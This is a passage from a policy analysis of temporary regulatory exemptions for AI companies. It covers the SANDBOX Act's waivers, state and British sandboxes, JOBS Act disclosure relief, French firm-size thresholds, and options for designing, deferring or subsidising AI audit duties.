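| The firm can renew it | Up to four times, for 2 years each |

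If an agency misses its deadline, OSTP must presume that the agency does not object. Deadlines stop an agency from blocking an application by ignoring it, which matters to a start-up that may run out of money while it waits. But an agency with too few staff could consent by default to a waiver it never examined. A safer rule would send applications to a second reviewer when the agency misses its deadline.

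OSTP could also overrule an agency that had examined and refused a waiver application. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that OSTP could apply for a waiver itself, appeal against an agency's refusal and then decide its own appeal. Any firm could then apply to use that waiver. An office whose task is to promote AI would make the final decision on waiving a car-safety or banking rule that another agency understands better.

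The two-year term is misleading, because OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm had broken its agreement. A firm that followed its agreement could therefore expect to keep its waiver for ten years. It would not have to show that it still needed the waiver, whereas American refineries at least nominally have to show need when they ask for another year's exemption from biofuel rules.

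The programme would end after twelve years. If waivers end with it, a firm admitted in the first year could keep its waiver for the full ten years, but one admitted in the ninth could keep it for only about three. The last firms to enter would get the least help, as they did under Britain's 2011 exemption for start-ups.

A temporary waiver could also lead to permanent repeal. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to amend or abolish, based on the programme's results, and Congress could vote on it under a fast-track procedure. Repeal would lift the rule for incumbents too, so the firms that had held waivers would lose their advantage.

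The waivers would cover federal regulations and guidance, but not laws passed by Congress or the states, so a waiver could not release a start-up from SB 53 or Colorado's law. Firms would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages.

### Who would use the waivers

Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete" and was "NOT a free pass", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, presents sandboxes as a way to find better policies where old rules hold back new AI products.

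The argument that small firms would gain most from a waiver rests on the fixed cost of compliance. A bank can pay a legal department to work out how an old rule applies to new software, while a start-up may have to give up the product. But the bill is open to applicants of any size or age, and applying also has a fixed cost, which is harder for small firms to cover.

Suppose an application costs $150,000 in legal work and has a 60% chance of success. A start-up that would save $100,000 a year from a two-year waiver can expect to save $120,000, which is less than the application costs. A bank that would save $5 million a year can expect to save $6 million. If both assume they will get all four renewals, the expected savings rise to $600,000 for the start-up and $30 million for the bank. Longer waivers make it worthwhile for the start-up to apply, but most of the benefit still goes to the bank.

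Large companies' requests suggest that they would use the programme. Kraus describes business groups' answers when OSTP asked which federal rules hold back AI. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large companies, wanted to exempt generative AI from guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, welcomed the bill.

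In the credit example, a waiver could hurt loan applicants, because a person refused a loan without a useful explanation cannot tell whether the lender relied on a mistake. The bill requires agencies to weigh the "risk of economic damage", but defines this as physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A wrongly refused loan does not fit that definition, although an agency could still object that the refusal was unfair or deceptive. The programme could not waive the basic duty to give reasons, which Congress set by statute, so it could loosen only the detailed regulations.

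The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter against the bill because the waivers could last a decade. In September 2026, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

In mid-2026, AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025) listed no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

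The CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency, has included a narrower version of the idea. Its "AI Innovation Labs" would let financial companies test AI under relaxed oversight. In August 2026 a coalition of 78 organisations asked Senate leaders to remove the labs from the bill, saying companies could develop AI while obeying existing consumer and civil-rights rules, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

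### Results from Utah, Texas and Britain

Utah has run an AI sandbox since 2024. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a firm for twelve months, and can extend this once by up to twelve more. Two of the best-known participants are start-ups, which is some evidence that small firms will use such programmes.

The first, ElizaChat, makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The second is Doctronic, whose software can renew prescriptions for around 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one, under an agreement announced in January 2026. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software works alone. This is a useful way to phase out supervision because it depends on how many cases the software has handled, not only on how much time has passed.

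Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Renewing prescriptions is a different task, and the figure does not measure whether patients who renew prescriptions through the software stay as healthy as other patients.

Texas opened its programme in January 2026 and allows tests of up to 36 months. A firm that takes the full term cannot finish before 2029, so the programme cannot yet show what happens to firms when the rules return.

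The best statistical evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016 and admitted firms in batches. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) used the different entry dates to compare how fundraising changed for firms that joined and for firms that had not. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50%, so a 10% chance in a given period would become 15%.

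The entry dates help separate the sandbox's effect from a general boom in financial technology. They account less well for selection, because the regulator chose firms with promising products, and investors might have backed some of them anyway. The study measures money raised, which benefits the firms but does not show that their customers were better off or safer.

The British result may not apply to the SANDBOX Act, even if joining the British sandbox did cause firms to raise more money. Those firms got advice and close supervision from a regulator that had examined their plans, and most still had to obtain authorisation, so investors could take admission as a sign of quality. Investors would learn much less from an American waiver that a firm received because an agency missed a deadline.

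### The same rejection from a small employer

A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects loses the same job whether the employer has ten staff or ten thousand. Small employers can together reject as many people as a large one, even though each rejects fewer, which is the usual argument for exempting them. A thousand ten-person employers that each screen 40 applicants a year screen 40,000 in total, as many as one very large employer might. If they all use the same tool and it wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, 800 people are wrongly rejected in either case. An exemption based on each employer's size doesn't account for this total, so it makes sense to put the duty to test on the tool's developer.

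An applicant may also find it harder to get compensation from a small employer. In discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between the employer and the developer. Suppose a court awards an applicant $50,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to a small employer that has since gone bankrupt. The applicant may recover only the developer's $20,000, unless other state law makes the developer liable for the whole amount. The law also voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer cannot use its bargaining power to make a small customer pay the developer's share.

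The SANDBOX Act would require a firm to disclose its waiver on a public website, but job applicants have little reason to look there. The bill protects consumers' rights to sue but does not define "consumer", whereas Colorado's law expressly includes job applicants. Federal discrimination statutes would still protect applicants, since the programme could waive only regulations. But applicants would have to suspect discrimination before they could use those statutes, and an employer with a waiver might no longer have to keep the records that would prove it.

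## How a temporary exemption in an AI rule could be designed

American securities law already has a temporary exemption with most of the parts an AI rule would need. It lets "emerging growth companies", which have recently sold shares to the public for the first time, disclose less for several years. Congress created it in the JOBS Act of April 2012 to encourage more small companies to list on the stock market.

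### Up to five years of lighter disclosure

When an emerging growth company goes public, it still has to publish audited accounts, but for two years instead of three. It can disclose less about executives' pay and delay adopting some new accounting standards. It also doesn't need an outside auditor to vouch for its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate.

The relief lasts for up to five years after listing. According to the SEC's *Emerging Growth Companies* (2024), a page from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, it ends early if the company:

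- reaches $1.235 billion in annual revenue
- issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years
- becomes a "large accelerated filer", which generally means that outside investors hold at least $700 million of its shares and it has been reporting to the SEC for a year.

The SEC adjusts the revenue limit for emerging growth companies (EGCs) for inflation every five years, most recently in 2022, when it raised the limit from $1.07 billion to $1.235 billion, according to Davis Polk's *EGC revenue cap raised to $1.235 billion*. A company that loses EGC status cannot regain it, even if its revenue falls the next year. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson says that a company that takes over another's SEC registration cannot qualify if the earlier company was ineligible.

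Suppose a company lists in March 2026, has revenue of $400 million that year and grows by 50% a year. Its revenue would pass the limit in 2029, two years before the five-year exemption was due to end. If outside investors held $700 million of its shares, the exemption would end in 2027 instead. Most companies that keep the exemption for the full five years stay fairly small.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much broader version. SEC Chair Atkins said in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) that the current five-year maximum would become a minimum. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late October. The market-value figures come from Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

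| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length of relief | At most five years | At least five years |
| Value of outside investors' shares that ends it | $700 million, after one year | $2 billion, after five years |
| Revenue that ends it | $1.235 billion | No limit |
| Companies with some form of lighter disclosure | 52% | 81% |

A company that stayed below $2 billion would keep the relief indefinitely. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the proposal, objects that this turns a temporary on-ramp into a permanent default. Atkins stressed when he announced the proposal that the companies still under the full rules would make up 93.5% of the market by value. That is less reassuring for someone whose savings are in one of the exempt companies than for someone who owns a little of every company.

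### More listings, but little sign of lower costs

Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO volume*, estimated that the Act led to 21 more listings a year, an increase of 25%, after accounting for share prices and economic growth. In the two years after it passed, American listings rose by 50%, compared with 14% in five other countries with large stock markets.

However, the lighter disclosure does not seem to have caused the increase. The Act also let companies send the SEC a confidential draft of their listing documents and gauge large investors' interest before announcing anything. About 90% of companies filed confidentially and over two-thirds gauged investors' interest, while the share using each disclosure exemption ranged from 13.5% to 53.2%. Confidentiality matters most to companies that don't want rivals to see their research, and about 16 of the 21 extra listings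 were in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Dambra and colleagues found no evidence that lower compliance costs brought more companies to the market. They call their results preliminary, partly because biotech shares were booming and technology companies, which also have secrets to protect, showed no similar response.

The exemptions did not make listing cheaper either. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) studied 312 emerging growth companies and found no reduction in their accounting, legal or underwriting fees. The larger companies that the Act made newly eligible also sold their shares further below the price they traded at afterwards, so they raised less money than they could have.

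*The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms* (Barth, Landsman and Taylor, 2017) estimated this additional discount at $10 million for the average company, or 7% of the money it raised. The study compared emerging growth companies with earlier ones that would have qualified had the Act existed. The discount was larger for companies that used more of the Act's provisions, which suggests that investors wanted compensation for knowing less. But companies chose which provisions to use, and some of those that disclosed least may have had more to hide. The accounting firm EY, which sells the audits of internal controls that the Act lets companies skip, supplied data for the study, though the Wharton School funded it.

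Investors also received worse advice after the Act loosened limits on research by analysts whose banks were selling the shares. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) found that these analysts became more optimistic and less accurate, and that people who bought after the analysts' first reports lost over 3% by the company's next earnings announcement.

The success of confidential filing is the most useful part of this evidence for AI rules. A regulator could privately review a new developer's draft safety documents before launch. This might encourage new companies to enter the market without exempting them from any duty.

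### French firms that stop at 49 employees

The American relief ends when a company grows past a limit, so companies may try to stay below it. Researchers have studied this most closely in France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget, create a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing plan and file monthly reports on its employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms responded to these requirements.

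Far more manufacturers had 49 employees than 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below the limit were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would have grown without the limit.

The researchers estimated from the number of firms missing above the limit that the duties work like a 2.3% tax on labour. By their estimate, once a firm hires its fiftieth employee, compliance costs it about a fifth of one average salary a year, or roughly €6,700. Even this fairly small jump in cost visibly changed how many people firms employed.

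Garicano and colleagues estimate a loss of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Most of this loss comes from compliance and unemployment rather than clustering. In the 1.3% version, nearly all the loss is money and time that firms spend on compliance, and employing people in the wrong firms lowers output by only 0.02% of GDP. The 3.4% figure is higher mainly because of unemployment, since French wages do not fall enough to offset the duties. Both estimates leave out wider benefits, such as fewer accidents. The clustering is strong evidence that firms respond to thresholds, but the GDP figures depend much more on the model.

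American companies also keep the value of their outside investors' shares below disclosure thresholds. According to a Columbia Business School summary, Michael Ewens and Kairong Xiao used this behaviour to estimate that compliance costs companies near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. They concluded that these costs explain little of the fall in the number of American public companies since the 1990s.

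### An audit duty of $1 million a year

Suppose a new law requires every company that sells AI to have an outside auditor check its systems each year. The audit costs $1 million whatever the company's size, and lawmakers want to spare smaller companies.

An AI rule could exempt every company with revenue below $100 million and impose the full duty above it. Or it could phase in the cost between $50 million and $150 million, so that a company with revenue of $100 million pays half. The table assumes that companies earn a profit of 10% of revenue before paying for the audit.

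| Revenue | Profit with no audit | Profit with a cliff at $100 million | Profit with a phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $99 million | $9.9 million | $9.9 million | $9.41 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $9 million | $9.5 million |
| $109 million | $10.9 million | $9.9 million | $10.31 million |
| $150 million | $15 million | $14 million | $14 million |

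With the cliff, a company that grows from $99 million to $109 million in revenue earns the same profit, so it has no financial reason to take on the extra customers unless it expects to keep growing. With the phase-in, each additional $1 million of revenue brings in $100,000 of profit and adds $10,000 to the cost of the audit, so growth always increases profit. The disadvantage is that companies with revenue between $50 million and $100 million have to start paying earlier.

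The cliff would matter most to slow-growing companies. A company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $100 million to $110 million in about seven weeks, and would be unlikely to turn customers away to postpone a $1 million bill. A time limit also weakens the incentive to stay small. A French firm with 49 employees avoids the extra duties for as long as it stays that size, whereas an AI company in the last year of its exemption could save at most $1 million by limiting its growth.

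An audit is harder to phase in than a tax because a partial audit may be worthless. Lawmakers could require companies in the middle of the range to have an audit every second year, or to audit only their riskiest product. Or they could require a full audit every year and have the government pay a share of the bill that shrinks as the company grows.

### When the exemption period should start

If lawmakers also limit the exemption to three years, they could count those years from the company's founding, from its first release of an AI model, or from the first release of each model.

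The table applies these options to two companies. The first is a start-up founded in January 2030 that releases its first model in January 2032 and replaces it every two years. The second is a large company that has sold AI since 2024 and moves its AI business to a new subsidiary every three years. The table leaves out the revenue limits to isolate the effect of the starting date.

| Exemption counted from | Start-up | Large company, no affiliation rule | Large company, with an affiliation rule |
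|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Exempt until January 2033 | Always exempt | Not exempt |
| First release | Exempt until January 2035 | Always exempt | Not exempt |
| Release of each model | Always exempt | Always exempt | Always exempt if it replaces its models in time |

Counting the exemption from the founding date gives this start-up only one year of sales before it has to pay for an audit. This approach would be especially hard on companies that need years of research before they can sell anything. Counting from the first release gives every newcomer three years of sales, but a company could delay the start by continuing to call its product a test version. The law could prevent this by treating the first paying customer, or the first thousand users, as a release.

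Without an affiliation rule, the large company can restart either of the first two clocks by forming a new subsidiary. Over twelve years, four subsidiaries would save it $12 million in audits, probably far more than they cost to set up. An affiliation rule prevents this by giving each subsidiary the founding and release dates of the oldest company in its group. It should also add up the group's revenue. French firms can avoid the duties that begin at 50 employees by splitting into smaller companies. Garicano and colleagues found that the number of firms dropped less sharply at 50 employees when they counted subsidiaries together, which suggests that some firms may do this.

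The affiliation rule does not stop a large company from using the third starting point, which gives each new model its own exemption period, because a new model qualifies whoever owns it. Only a revenue limit for the whole corporate group would make the large company subject to audits. Even then, a small company could avoid audits permanently by replacing its models often, and regulators would have to decide whether each update counted as a new model. The company's first release is the best of the three starting points.

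A subsidiary can also leave its group. Georgiev gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric and now has about 75,000 employees. It already meets the full disclosure rules, but the SEC's proposal would move it back to the lighter ones because it has reported under its own name for less than five years. An affiliation rule would not prevent this, since the two companies are now independent. The law also needs a successor clause, so that a company taking over an existing AI business inherits that business's release date.

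An acquisition clause would end the exemption when control of an exempt start-up changes, much as a small biotech drug loses its protection from Medicare negotiation when its maker is acquired. Without this clause, if the law checks for affiliates only when a start-up first qualifies, a large company could buy the start-up, keep the exemption and sell its own models through the start-up. The buyer might get six months to arrange an audit. The definition of control should cover contracts as well as shares, because a large company could otherwise take a 40% stake and run the business through a licensing deal.

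### Why a few years is a long time in AI

The American relief can last five years partly because a newly listed company's size usually changes slowly. An AI service can grow much faster. A service that starts with 50,000 users and doubles every six months would have 800,000 after two years, 3.2 million after three and about 51 million after five. Few services could keep growing at that rate for five years, but lawmakers have to plan for the ones that grow quickly.

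With users doubling every six months, 53% of all use during a two-year exemption also falls in the last six months. If harm rises in line with use, ending the exemption after eighteen months would avoid more than half of the harm and cost the company only $500,000 in audit fees. The first months of an exemption therefore help a company most relative to the risk.

A limit on users would catch services that grow faster than lawmakers expected. Suppose the exemption ends after two years or at one million users, whichever comes first. The service in the example would reach the time limit first. One that doubled every three months would reach one million users after 13 months. With only a time limit, it would grow to 12.8 million users while still exempt. The company would have to count its users about once a month, because with a yearly count even the slower service could grow to almost four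 million users before anybody noticed it had passed one million.

A revenue limit cannot account for the harm a system could do, because a free service can have millions of users and no revenue. The audit duty therefore needs a user limit based on potential harm and a revenue limit based on what the company can afford.

### Small developers and dangerous models

Neither limit measures how dangerous a single use of a model could be. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it has only one user. If the developer lets people download it, there may be no reliable user count, and the developer cannot take the model back.

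A small company can build a capable model because it doesn't have to start from scratch. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers who advise companies, describe distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and can pass on powerful abilities with a fraction of the computing. Better designs also reduce the computing a developer needs. Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as much text.

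The subject of the training data matters too. An American rule on investment in Chinese AI companies bans certain deals involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the limit is a tenth of that for models trained mainly on biological data. California's SB 53, which uses computing and revenue thresholds, states that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

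Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below a computing threshold, as the French firms stop at 49 employees, and leave a model with errors that more training would have fixed. They present this as a possibility and give no evidence that any developer has done it.

### Duties that can wait

Lawmakers can reduce the danger by deferring only some duties, mainly those that would still provide most of their benefit if a company performed them two years late.

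| Duty | Effect of a two-year delay | Could it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Problems stay hidden longer, but an auditor can still find them | Yes, for lower-risk systems |
| Publishing a risk-management policy | The public learns later how the company works | Yes |
| Filing detailed technical documents | The regulator reads them later | Yes, if the company keeps its records |
| Keeping test results and logs | The evidence may be gone for good | No |
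| Reporting serious incidents | Other companies may repeat the same failure | No |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | The harm may already have happened | No |
| Protecting a powerful model from theft | Nobody can reliably recover a stolen copy | No |

Keeping records is usually much cheaper than turning them into formal documents, so a start-up could save its test results from the first day and write the formal documents when its exemption ends. Incident reporting is also a small burden for a careful company, because it would rarely have anything to report. California already requires small developers of very powerful models to report incidents.

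Requiring every company to test for dangerous abilities is harder to justify because the tests can be expensive. A start-up that ranks applicants for shop jobs shouldn't have to test whether its software can help someone build a weapon, although it should check whether the software treats applicants fairly. The law could require tests only for dangers that a system could plausibly create, based on its abilities, its training data and the models it learned from.

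### Helping companies pay for the audit

Governments can also make a duty cheaper without waiving it. Suppose 200 small developers each face the $1 million audit. A government could pay 80% of each bill. It could run a public laboratory that does the testing in each audit for $300,000 instead of $600,000. Or it could spend $10 million on standard tests and templates that cut the price of every audit by 30%.

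| Policy | Developers pay in the first year | Government pays in the first year | Audits done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duty | $200 million | $0 | 200 |
| Exemption | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Fee relief | $40 million | $160 million | 200 |
| Public testing | $80 million | $60 million | 200 |
| Shared tools | $140 million | $10 million | 200 |

The exemption leaves some people harmed by problems that an audit would have found. Because this harm does not appear in any budget, the exemption seems free. Public testing costs $140 million in total, or $700,000 per audit, so it is better than the exemption if the average audit prevents more than $700,000 of harm. If audits prevent less than that, the exemption may be better, but lawmakers should then ask whether the duty is worthwhile for small companies at all.

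Fee relief is the simplest help to provide and the easiest to waste. If the government pays 80% of the audit fee, an auditor can raise its price by $200,000 and the developer pays only $40,000 more. A fixed grant of $800,000 would give developers more reason to look for a cheaper auditor. Britain used a similar approach when it paid small energy suppliers extra for running feed-in tariffs.

A public laboratory could delay launches if 200 companies wanted tests in the same few months. Its staff would also need to be independent of the officials who decide whether a company has broken the law. Shared tools cost the government the least and remain useful as more companies enter, but if every developer runs the same tests, they may all miss the same fault. Each developer would also still pay $700,000, which is too much for a company with $2 million in revenue, so such a company would need a grant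 or a deferral as well.

### Does an exemption make safety look optional?

Any exemption can make a safety duty look optional. If lawmakers let the least experienced companies skip an audit for two years, established companies can ask why they need one every year. The SEC's proposal supports this concern. Congress wrote the lighter rules for new companies in 2012, and fourteen years later the SEC proposed extending them to most companies on the market. Established AI companies could likewise ask to be included in any exemption that appears to do no harm in its first few years.

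Supporters of exemptions reply that uniform duties favour incumbents, since the $1 million audit would take half the revenue of a company with $2 million in sales. Appenzeller and Perault, whose employer invests in start-ups, argue that high compliance costs would make the AI market more concentrated and give consumers fewer choices. They are right that the burden is unequal, but the evidence from stock-market listings gives them less support, because disclosure exemptions did not measurably lower the cost of listing or attract more companies. However, an audit that costs half a company's revenue is a much bigger obstacle than most of the duties in those studies.

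The objection is strongest for duties that prevent immediate or irreversible harm, and the reply is strongest for expensive checks and paperwork. Lawmakers could therefore require incident reports and necessary safety tests from every company, and defer or subsidise the audit. They could also keep an exempt company fully liable for any harm it causes, so that skipping the audit would not excuse it from building a safe product. Because a start-up may have too little money to pay for serious harm, lawmakers could also require it to carry insurance. An insurer might then ask for some of the same tests as an auditor, and the start-up would still have to pay for them.
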